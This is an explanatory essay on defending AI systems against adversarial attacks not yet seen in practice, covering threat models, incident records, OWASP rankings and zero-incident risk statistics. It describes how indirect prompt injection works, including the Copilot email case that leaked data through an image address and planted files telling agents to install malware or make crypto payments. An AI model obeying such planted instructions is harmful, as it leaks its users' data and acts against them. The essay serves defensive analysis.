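# Preparing defences against adversarial attacks that have not yet been seen in practice

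## What it means to defend against an attack nobody has yet seen

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave through its inputs, its training data or its access to tools. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of such attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email would get it past a filter. Since then, researchers have often demonstrated attacks years before the first publicly known use of them for gain or harm. Meanwhile, whoever runs the AI system has to decide which attacks to prepare for, and how much, with hardly any experience to go on.

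Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read an employee's email and documents, is a good example. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks found three ways to steal a company's data through it. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions, and the employee doesn't need to open it. When Copilot later processes the email during an ordinary request, it can follow the instructions, look up confidential material and send it out. In one version, Copilot put the material into the web address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched that address, which sent the material to the attacker's server. Microsoft already had protections against this kind of attack, but they failed. It has since patched all three flaws, and Cato knew of no customer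 harmed by them.

The attack worked on a commercial product and had no known victims. The patches did not rule out more flaws of this kind, since some of the same researchers had found a flaw with similar effects more than a year earlier. A company that uses an assistant like this one has to think about the next flaw, which neither it nor Microsoft has seen.

### The basic kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) gives the standard formulation, in which the attacker starts from an image x and looks for the nearest image x′ that the classifier f puts into a wrong class ŷ. Formally, the attacker minimises ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = ŷ. The change is usually so small that a person comparing the two images barely notices it.

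A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. The attacker is the user, who might present a request for weapon-making instructions as fiction so that the model complies.

In indirect prompt injection, the method used on Copilot, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system reads and follows them against its user's wishes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that on the web, the hidden text can come from a site's owner or from anyone else who contributes to the page.

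Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker needs some access to the training set, which the other three attacks do not require. The damage may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it.

### Threat models, and an example

Suppose a firm has an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send messages. Suppose also that a prompt injection that leaked the mailbox to a stranger would cost the firm $2 million, and that 25 similar deployments have run for a year with no known incident.

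Before the firm can say whether its assistant is safe it has to say from whom. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, break it into four elements: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. For the email assistant a first attempt might run like this:

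- Goal: an outside thief wants to read the firm's confidential mail.
- Knowledge: she knows which commercial assistant the firm uses, but not how the firm has set it up.
- Capabilities: she can send any number of emails to any address at the firm. She cannot touch the model, its training data or the staff's accounts.
- Strategy: she buys a subscription to the same assistant, practises until one of her emails works, and sends that email to the firm.

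Practising an attack before using it has a long history. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who train a substitute for the target classifier, develop the attack on the substitute and then use it against the target. They also doubt that a true "zero-knowledge" attacker exists, because anyone who attacks a system has some idea of what it is for and what kind of data it takes.

Small changes to the threat model change which defences make sense. If the thief can also edit a shared document that the assistant reads, a filter on incoming email will not stop her. If she wants to disable the assistant rather than steal the mail (an attack on "availability", in Biggio and Roli's terms), blocking messages to strangers does little good. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that researchers usually fill in the four elements by describing only the attacker's relation to the model, when the model is one component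 of a larger system. The Copilot attack supports their point, because the data escaped through Bing, which a threat model limited to the language model would have left out.

### Four states of a threat

People who say that nobody has seen an attack can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate four states.

An attack is conceivable when someone can describe how it would work but no one has made it work. Attacks on email assistants were conceivable before any email assistants existed. An attack is demonstrated once researchers make it work, as Cato's researchers did against Copilot.

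In the third state, real attackers have tried the attack on real targets, but without much skill or success. Indirect prompt injection on web pages has been at roughly this point. When Google searched an archive of the public web for it, it found mostly pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and a small number of unsophisticated attempts at theft. It saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. More recently, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

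An attack reaches the fourth state when someone uses it effectively in practice. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit research organisation, cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of over 77 million dollars.

Some cases fall between the third state and the fourth. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file that researchers found on a customer's machine. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, and it contained instructions for any AI agent that read it to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. The attack was not especially crude, but it is hard to call it effective, because the researchers say they caught it before it did meaningful damage.

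MITRE has its own grading in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in a real incident. (A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do.) Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these grades. Ordinary software security has a similar scale, which Rapid7 (2023) gives as unreported, proof-of-concept and attacked.

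The ATLAS grades are finer than the four states for attacks still in research, where it matters whether an attack has worked on a realistic system or only on a laboratory model. They are coarser for attacks seen in practice, because "realized" covers both a clumsy attempt and a theft of millions. They also leave out attacks that are only conceivable. According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), MITRE builds the catalogue from attacks already on record, not from scenarios about the future.

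"Not yet seen" can refer to any of the first three states, and the defender is unsure of something different in each. When an attack is only conceivable, the defender doesn't know whether it would work. Once researchers have demonstrated it, the question is whether anyone will bother to use it, and after the first crude attempts, the question is how quickly the attackers will improve.

Whether an attack has been seen also depends on how narrowly one describes it. Attackers have tried indirect prompt injection in the wild, but going by the Copilot case, stealing a mailbox through a firm's email assistant has only been demonstrated. A security team and a finance department could each choose the description that suits them and both be right. An attack's status can also change. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported that by August 2026 criminals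 were developing tools for such attacks.

### Proactive and reactive defence

Biggio and Roli use the history of spam to explain the two basic approaches a defender can take. Early filters looked at the text of an email, so spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the whole message into an attached image, where a text filter could not read it. Defenders responded with lists of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters websites use to block spam programs, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

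In reactive defence, the attacker studies the system and crafts an attack, then the designer studies the attack and builds a countermeasure. In proactive defence, the designer goes through this cycle before deployment by identifying the relevant threats, simulating the attacks, devising countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeating the process. A reactive version of the invented firm would wait for a mailbox to be leaked, find the email responsible and block others like it. A proactive version would write malicious emails and send them to the assistant before it handled any customer's mail, and perhaps decide that the assistant may not write to strangers without an employee's approval.

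Biggio and Roli favour the proactive approach because a reactive one cannot prevent an attack that has never occurred before. That is true almost by definition, but it does not settle which approach is the better use of money. The spam story gives some support to reacting, since the volume of image spam did eventually fall. But a single spam email does little harm, and filter designers could learn from millions of them, whereas the firm with the email assistant might lose 2 million dollars (the illustrative figure) in the first attack it could learn from.

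Serban and colleagues point out that most research on defences against adversarial examples deals with one threat, a change of limited size to a single image. Researchers already know that threat well, so most of this work is arguably reactive, even though the defences are supposed to get ahead of attackers.

The objection seems right. As the four states help to show, a defence can be built after researchers have demonstrated an attack but before criminals use it, so whether it is proactive depends on whose attack one has in mind. The usual meaning, a defence built before anyone has observed the attack it is meant to stop, works well enough if "observed" means observed in the wild. But a defence fitted to the published version of an attack may still fail against the version that criminals eventually use. Serban and colleagues make a related point. They think most proposed defences give a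 false sense of security because their designers assume that the attacker does not know the defence is there. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to beat it, breaks that assumption.

### Why it is hard to prepare

An attack in any of the first three states has produced few incidents, so the defender has no useful count of successes, no typical loss and no list of favourite targets. The 25 deployments in the example could have gone a year without a known incident because the attack is difficult, or because thieves have not tried it yet. One of them may also have lost a mailbox without knowing it. The Copilot attack did not require the employee to click on anything, so there was no moment when they might have noticed that something was wrong.

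The incentives to prepare for unseen attacks are weak. A defence costs money now, and if it works, nothing visible happens. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should give priority to adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detection. That is a reasonable question from someone with a limited budget. Premature warnings make funding even harder to get. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022 three in ten cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. At the end of 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues could find only a few recorded security failures of machine-learning systems in the wild, and in some of those the attackers had simply guessed.

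With no real attacker to test against, a red team attacking the email assistant has to decide what kind of thief to play. Serban and colleagues warn that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may bear no relation to real ones. If the assistant passes, the firm has learned only that it can withstand the attacker its testers imagined. Apruzzese and colleagues give evidence that real attackers tend to prefer simple tactics, so a red team of specialists may spend months on an elaborate attack that no thief would bother with, while a team that only replays published attacks may miss what a patient thief would find in a week.

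Each difficulty makes the others worse. Suppose the firm's head of security asks for money to have staff approve the assistant's outgoing messages. The finance director asks how often this kind of theft happens, hears of no known case in 25 deployments, and says no. Without the money, nobody keeps a proper log of what the assistant read before it sent each message. If a mailbox leaks, the firm may blame a stolen password, and the count of known injections stays at zero.

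The red team also has a small budget, for the same reason, and no captured email to copy, so it makes one up. When the made-up email works, the finance director can reply that real criminals would not do it that way, and the head of security cannot prove him wrong. A firm that does not know what an attack would look like also has to guess which traces to keep in its logs.

A real theft would resolve much of this. The firm would have an incident to count, a loss to put in the budget request and an email to test with, but it would already have lost the mailbox. If the theft happened at one of the other deployments, the firm would learn of it only if the victim noticed and was willing to report it.

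## Reading a thin record of real attacks

The firm with the email assistant knows of 25 similar deployments and no thefts (both figures are illustrative). Researchers have gathered better evidence. They have asked practitioners whether anyone has attacked their AI systems, examined inputs that confused a security company's product, searched an archive of billions of web pages for hidden instructions, and sorted thousands of records from public databases. They found mostly crude attacks and very few sophisticated ones. These findings are reassuring only to the extent that each search would have turned up sophisticated attacks if there had been any.

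### Asking practitioners

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. According to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants did not know how to respond and worried mainly about poisoning. The interviews were about fears, so they give little idea of how often attacks happened, but they suggest that many organisations would not have noticed one.

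In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) gave 139 practitioners an anonymous questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether anyone had already circumvented the AI systems they worked with. Respondents reported real cases of poisoning and of evasion (the use of adversarial examples). They worried more about other security problems, such as botnets and weak access control, and the researchers concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents.

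These answers are hard to turn into a rate. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Nine of the people they approached looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their area. If those nine had never seen an attack, leaving them out makes attacks look more common than they were. Another declined for confidentiality reasons, which could bias the result the other way.

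Some respondents were also poorly placed to recognise an attack. Only 29% said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and about a third knew about security. Many did not distinguish security (attacks on a system) from safety (unintended failures), so they may have reported some accidents as attacks and vice versa. The questionnaire included an invented threat to check whether respondents would call anything relevant, but this could not detect someone mistaking a poisoned dataset for a badly labelled one.

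The survey shows that by 2022 there had been attacks the media had not covered, so anyone who judged the danger by the news at that time had an incomplete record.

### A month of phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues avoided relying on what people notice and remember by examining the inputs themselves. A cybersecurity company gave them access to logs from a commercial product that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The product runs several image classifiers on a picture of each page. One identifies the logo, for example, and another detects login forms. When the product can't classify a page confidently, it passes the page to a human analyst.

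The researchers limited themselves to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. Out of hundreds of thousands of inputs that month, the product had marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were hard for the product to classify for non-adversarial reasons, such as a new logo that was not in its training data.

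Attackers in research papers typically use the model's gradient to calculate which small change to each pixel would mislead the model most. The 100 suspicious pages showed little sign of this. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. Some pages combined tricks, such as the six that had neither a name nor a logo. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

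Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers do try to get past these classifiers, sometimes succeed, and prefer methods that take little effort. They admit that they would have to ask the attacker to be certain how a given page was made.

The study is also limited by its sample, which contained only pages that the product classified with low confidence. An adversarial example good enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence would never have reached an analyst. The study is therefore strong evidence that crude attacks were common, but much weaker evidence that elaborate ones were rare. Any defender who looks for new attacks among an existing system's alarms has the same problem.

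Lack of ability does not seem to explain the absence of elaborate attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and one of them was a single person who took 12 days. But 12 days is a lot of work for little gain if a phisher can do well enough by blurring a logo. The elaborate attack might become worthwhile once detectors can catch pages with blurred logos.

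### Searching the public web

Indirect prompt injection is closer to the threat the firm faces, and anyone can search public web pages for it. In April 2026, Google published the results of a large search of Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion web pages.

The main difficulty was false alarms. Most of the text that looked like a prompt injection came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore filtered the text in three steps. It first searched for well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI" or a command to ignore instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed what was left.

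Apart from the pranks and the business promotion, Google found site owners who wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context, which is harmless. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one of them sent agents to a page that streams endless text, apparently to waste their resources. A few pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Google's example of attempted data theft was an experiment by the site's author. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security firm Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious instructions in its own search.

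Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as a sign of growing interest among attackers, which is plausible, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Some of the increase could come from one person copying the same text onto many pages, and some may come from curious website owners, since the malicious category includes experiments.

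The method also has gaps, some of which Google acknowledges. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, so most social media is missing. It also contains no private email, so a search of the web would not find the attack in the firm's threat model, in which a thief emails her instructions to one employee.

A search for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. For example, an email that asks the assistant, in ordinary business English, to attach last quarter's contracts to its reply would match none of those phrases. Google's scan covered the text of pages, so it would also have missed instructions inside an image. A careful attacker could show the archive's crawler a clean page and serve the malicious version only to AI agents. All of these methods take more skill than a prank, so the search was most likely to miss the attackers defenders have most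 reason to worry about.

A scan of this kind also cannot show whether any AI system obeyed the instructions. It counts only the attempts that someone left in public.

As of February 2026, criminals were probably not putting the published data-stealing prompts on ordinary websites in large numbers. Google was looking for exactly that sort of text and would probably have seen it. But a search like this goes out of date within months. Google expected attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication, and later reports of criminals developing tools, and of pages that try to trigger cryptocurrency payments, fit that expectation.

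### What gets into a public database

Before they turned to phishing pages, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. "Evasion" returned 2 results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. This kind of search also depends on vocabulary, since a journalist who covers a fraud against a facial recognition system will probably call it a fraud and may never use either term.

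Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Many entries therefore begin with a researcher's discovery and involve no real attack. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) cites a report by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. Among the AI agent projects that OWASP tracked, the workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories (public notices of a flaw), with 57, followed by the coding agent Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15.

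These numbers are not a reliable ranking of danger, because a project may collect advisories for having bad code, for being examined by many people, or because the people who run it are conscientious about publishing. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw without asking its customers to install anything, so it has less reason to publish a notice. Without a notice, the flaw may never enter a database unless the people who found it write about it, as Cato's researchers did with Copilot.

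Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, make the record still harder to read. Google runs one for its AI products. The researcher reports the flaw privately and gets paid, and whether the public hears of it usually depends on the company's rules and whether the researcher wants to publish. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many of these flaws end up in a public database.

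A complete list of paid bounties would help to show how difficult an attack is. If outsiders regularly earned bounties for stealing the contents of mailboxes through email assistants, a firm that offers such an assistant could no longer assume that the attack was too hard for thieves. The list would still not be a record of attacks in the wild, since the people who claim bounties are mostly researchers.

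The record is fullest where attackers have to work in public. In March 2026, as Help Net Security describes, someone put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many AI agent frameworks depend on. The compromised version was available for three hours on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. In another case, an attacker published a connector for AI agents called postmark-mcp, released fifteen clean versions to build trust, and then added a line of code that sent data out. Researchers could find that line because the package was public, but they have no such access to the email that arrives at a private company.

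Partly for this reason, the record is growing unevenly. The 2025 edition of OWASP's report on agents listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cited known flaws, vendors' notices or breach reports for nearly every category of risk. Most of the new data on attacks came from coding agents, so a firm that runs one now has far more real cases to study than a firm with an email assistant.

### OWASP's ranking

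In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list of the most serious security risks for software that uses large language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes on the risks, but this one also used records of what had gone wrong. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told the security company ReversingLabs that his team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. The team built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote made up 75% of the final ranking and the records 25%.

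Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection again ranked first in OWASP's LLM top ten, but would not have made the list on incident records alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Coker, 2026). Invicti, a security vendor, goes further in its commentary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), telling readers that a low count means the defences are working.

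This could be true, but the same explanation would fit a threat that practitioners overrate. If hardly any criminals were interested in prompt injection, security teams might still fear it, vote it into first place and spend money on stopping it, and the databases would still contain few incidents. The low count therefore cannot be evidence that the defences work.

If defences keep the number of incidents down, successful attacks should be more common where defences are missing. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route, so OWASP could sort its records by route and check whether undefended routes account for a disproportionate share of incidents. Companies' logs should also contain many blocked attempts.

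Comparing well-defended firms with badly defended ones would be less reliable. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Well-defended firms might therefore report more attacks even if their defences worked well.

OWASP's own advice makes the explanation harder to accept in full. It mainly recommends assuming that the model will be fooled and limiting the damage. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' resistance can't be the main reason the count is low. Limits placed around the models could be the reason, but excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it should have, has just climbed from sixth place to third. That suggests that many systems lack such limits.

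The way OWASP sorted the records may matter more than the defences do. Its report on agents, published about two months before the list, linked most of its incidents to prompt injection. The two documents cover different systems, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A single incident can also fit several categories. If a malicious email makes an assistant leak a mailbox, someone sorting the records could reasonably file the case under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If they tend to classify incidents by the damage rather than the cause, prompt injection will look rare however often attackers use it.

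Vulnerability databases may also be a poor fit for this weakness. Language models receive their instructions and the text they are reading as one stream, with no reliable way to mark which parts are commands. Nearly every product that uses a language model shares this problem, but the databases list specific flaws in specific products.

The opposite happened with misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong or misleading output that people or other programs act on. It rose from ninth place to seventh because it ranked near the top in the records, although voters put it near the bottom. OWASP concludes that practitioners underestimate it, and may well be right. But misinformation usually involves no attacker, and someone who gets a wrong answer can often find out and has little reason to hide it. A thief tries hard to stay unnoticed, so counting both in the same way will tend to make theft look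 rarer by comparison.

First place may still be right, but the ranking rests mostly on expert opinion, which the records neither confirm nor do much to undermine.

### Four reasons for a missing incident

If nobody has heard of an attacker stealing emails through an email assistant, attackers may not have tried, or they may have tried and failed. They may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, or the victims may have noticed and kept quiet.

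The firm can separate these possibilities for its own mailbox by asking, in order, whether anyone has sent the assistant malicious instructions, whether the assistant followed them, and whether anyone at the firm noticed. A no to the first question means there have been no attempts, and a no to the second means the attempts failed. A no to the third means the firm has had a theft without knowing it. If the answer to all three is yes, the firm has a known incident and only has to decide whether to disclose it.

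The first question is hard to answer by searching the firm's old email for suspicious phrases because, like Google, the firm would find only what it already knows how to describe. A decoy mailbox may help. It has an assistant attached but no real business, so any email with instructions for the assistant is an attempted attack. If the decoy receives none, that suggests nobody is sending such emails indiscriminately, but it is much weaker evidence that no thief has picked this particular firm and written to a real employee.

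Failed attacks can also be recorded as something else. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam in layers, checking for automated behaviour and fake accounts before running a classifier on the content. If an early layer blocks an attacker, the logs will show a bot or a fake account, and nobody will learn that the attacker had a way to fool the classifier. Similarly, the firm's spam filter may have discarded malicious emails along with the advertising. The firm could feed the discarded emails to an isolated copy of the assistant that holds only fake documents. If some of them work there, real attackers have been trying and the filter has been stopping them, which would be direct evidence of a defence effect that OWASP's count cannot provide.

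To look for thefts that nobody noticed, the firm is better off starting from the damage. It can list every message the assistant sent and every web address it caused some program to fetch, pick out the odd ones and check what the assistant had read just before. The firm can do this without knowing what a malicious email looks like, but it has to cover every route by which data can leave. A list of sent messages would not have revealed the Copilot theft, where the data left in the address of an image. The firm could also plant a false password in the mailbox. If anyone tries to use it, someone has read mail they should not have, though the firm would still have to work out how.

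The firm can't check directly for unreported thefts at the other 25 deployments because it can't inspect their logs. Anonymous surveys help somewhat, provided victims know about the theft and are willing to answer. A legal duty to report would help more. If victims have been keeping quiet, reports should jump soon after the duty begins, without a similar jump in the attempts that decoys detect.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, describes this duty as falling on the maker of an assistant rather than the firm that uses it. If an attack through the assistant compromises a firm's mailbox and the firm never tells the maker, the maker may have nothing to report.

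The reasons can also differ from one deployment to another. Perhaps thieves have never attacked 20 of the 25, a spam filter has protected four, and one has had its mailbox stolen without its operator knowing (these numbers are also invented). "No known incidents" would describe all 25, but only the four with a working filter would provide evidence that their defences can stop a real attacker. For the 20, the phrase would mean only that nobody has attacked yet. Anyone calculating a probability from the 25 first has to decide how many of them thieves have attacked.

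## Estimating the danger when there are no incidents to count

Some surgeons faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication they had never seen could still happen, and recommended a simple formula for how large the risk might be. The firm with the email assistant can apply the same formula to its 25 deployments. The result shows that the risk could be larger than "no known incidents" suggests, but it rests on assumptions that thieves are likely to break. The firm therefore also has to consider whether the attack would make them money and what they are able to do.

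### The rule of three

Suppose a bad event has the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of getting through n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

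p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three sets 3/n as an upper limit on the risk per trial when n independent trials have produced no incidents. If the true risk were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no incidents would be less than 1 in 20. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30, since the approximation is rougher in small samples.

For the email assistant, each month of each deployment can count as a trial. The 25 deployments have run for a year, giving 300 trials (as before, the firm's figures are illustrative). With no thefts, the bound is 3/300, or 1% a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, so the clean record is compatible with about one firm in nine losing a mailbox each year.

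That calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every theft. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If people notice only a share d of thefts, the chance of a noticed theft in any month is d × p. With none noticed in n months, the upper bound on d × p is 3/n, so the upper bound on p is 3/(d × n). If the firm thinks that people would notice one theft in five, its 300 months count as only 60, the bound rises to 5% a month, and the chance of a theft within a year could be as high as 46%.

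One in five may be too high for an attack like the one on Copilot, which gave the employee nothing to click on. The firm could estimate its own share by staging a few thefts and counting how many its staff catch, but it would still have to guess the share for everyone else.

### Bounds and best estimates

Readers can easily mistake a bound of 11% for a prediction of 11%. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, think that decision-makers also need a best estimate, and that zero is not a useful one. They propose 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. With n = 300 months, this gives 0.13% a month, or about 1.6% a year. If people notice one theft in five, the estimate rises to roughly 8% a year.

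The gap between the two figures matters when the firm compares threats. Suppose the same 25 deployments lost two mailboxes to stolen passwords during the year. The natural estimate for password theft is 2/300, or 0.67% a month. A firm that compares this with the 1% from the rule of three will rank prompt injection as the bigger danger, even though it has seen two password thefts and no prompt injections. Quigley and colleagues warn against mixing methods in this way, and add that pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. A firm that takes the highest plausible theft rate, the lowest plausible chance of noticing and the largest plausible loss will produce a scenario much less likely than one in 20.

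A pessimistic estimate can also make a danger look less likely than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme was experimental, and she was its first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had not yet given any. Using the rule of three's pessimistic upper bound for the false-alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder, while using the paper's best estimate of that rate gives 5.3%.

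Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible risk seemed before seeing the data, and then update it. In one of their examples, none of the first 167 patients given a new X-ray contrast agent had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the old agent harmed about 0.15% of patients. A prior based on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%.

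The firm has no older agent to start from, because assistants that read email and act on it are new. It could use a standard prior designed to express ignorance, but these priors give very different estimates when the count is zero. After 300 clean months, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives a best estimate of 0.33% a month. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives half that, and other priors can give estimates arbitrarily close to zero. There is too little data to outweigh the firm's initial beliefs, so the firm should at least write them down for the finance director to challenge.

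### Attackers who choose their moment

The more serious problem is that the deployments may not be independent. If all 25 use the same assistant, an email that works on one will probably work on most of the others. The 300 deployment-months might then be closer to 12 trials, one for each month in which a thief could have found a working email and used it. With 12 trials and no incidents, the exact version of the calculation gives a bound of 22% a month, or 95% over a year, which is too high to be useful. Adding a thousand more copies of the same deployment would barely help, because an email that worked on one would probably work on most of them too.

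The rate of attacks can also jump, so quiet months are a poor guide to what comes next. A surgeon's hundredth patient is about as likely to suffer a complication as the ninety-ninth, but thieves may ignore email assistants for years and then attack hundreds of them in the week after someone shares a working tool. They may also hold back a method that works until the assistants have access to something worth stealing.

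A firm that expects a sudden jump in attacks should care mostly about the chance that they start in a given year. One year without attacks is weak evidence about that chance. Such a year has a probability of 95% if the chance is 5%, and 80% if the chance is 20%. Someone who initially thought those two chances equally likely would raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to only 54% after a year without attacks.

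The rule of three is more useful for attacks that arrive constantly from unconnected attackers. If a spam filter has blocked all of 10,000 real attempts, its operator can have some confidence in it, at least until the spammers change their methods. The firm doesn't know whether anyone has tried to attack the email assistant.

### When an attack pays

The firm can estimate the danger by asking whether a thief would make money from a theft. Apruzzese and colleagues regard economics as the main driver of security in practice, for attackers as well as defenders. Google uses the same reasoning to interpret its scan of the web. It thinks attackers weigh what an attack requires against what they would gain, and that indirect prompt injection used to be unattractive on both counts. The attacks seemed exotic and difficult, and even when one succeeded, the AI system often couldn't carry out the malicious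 action reliably.

In its simplest form, an attack pays when

N × s × g > C

where N is the number of victims the attacker can reach, s is the share of attempts that succeed, g is the attacker's gain from each success, and C is the total cost of finding the weakness and running the campaign. The gain is what the thief can get for the mail, which may be far less than the $2 million that the leak would cost the firm.

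Suppose a thief can reach 2,000 companies that use the same assistant, 1% of attempts would succeed, each stolen mailbox is worth $5,000 to her, and the campaign would cost $150,000. She would expect to take in $100,000, less than the campaign costs, so she doesn't attempt it. Then the assistant's developer releases a version that is more reliable at multi-step tasks, such as finding a set of documents and sending them somewhere. If that raises the success rate to 2%, her expected income doubles to $200,000 and the attack becomes profitable. Alternatively, the assistant stays the same, but the thief uses an AI agent to write and test the emails, which cuts her costs to $80,000 and makes the attack profitable at the old success rate. In both cases there was no earlier incident to warn anyone, because she had no reason to attempt the attack until it became profitable.

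Google expects both changes, arguing that more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and that attackers' own use of AI agents lowers the cost of attack. The second argument seems stronger. A more capable assistant may be better at carrying out a thief's instructions, but it may also be better at recognising that they don't come from its user, and s depends on both. Cheaper automation has no such offsetting effect, and AI coding agents are good at the kind of engineering that seems to hold attackers back. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, as saying that the money went on engineering a tool to produce many varied attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than on computing a single adversarial example.

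A firm may be attacked even if breaking its assistant would cost more than its own mailbox is worth to a thief. As Schechter and Smith explain in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, a thief who finds a flaw in a widely used product can spread the cost over everyone who uses it. A small firm with dull email may therefore be a victim because 1,999 others have the same assistant.

Schechter and Smith also work out what a flaw is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another. Each theft brings in s × g on average, minus the expected punishment, which is the probability q of a conviction multiplied by its cost F to the thief. Each theft also has a probability e of exposing the flaw, after which the maker patches it and the spree ends. The thief gets to use the flaw a second time with probability 1 − e, a third time with probability (1 − e)², and so on, and this series adds up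 to 1/e. The value of the flaw is therefore:

(s × g − q × F) / e

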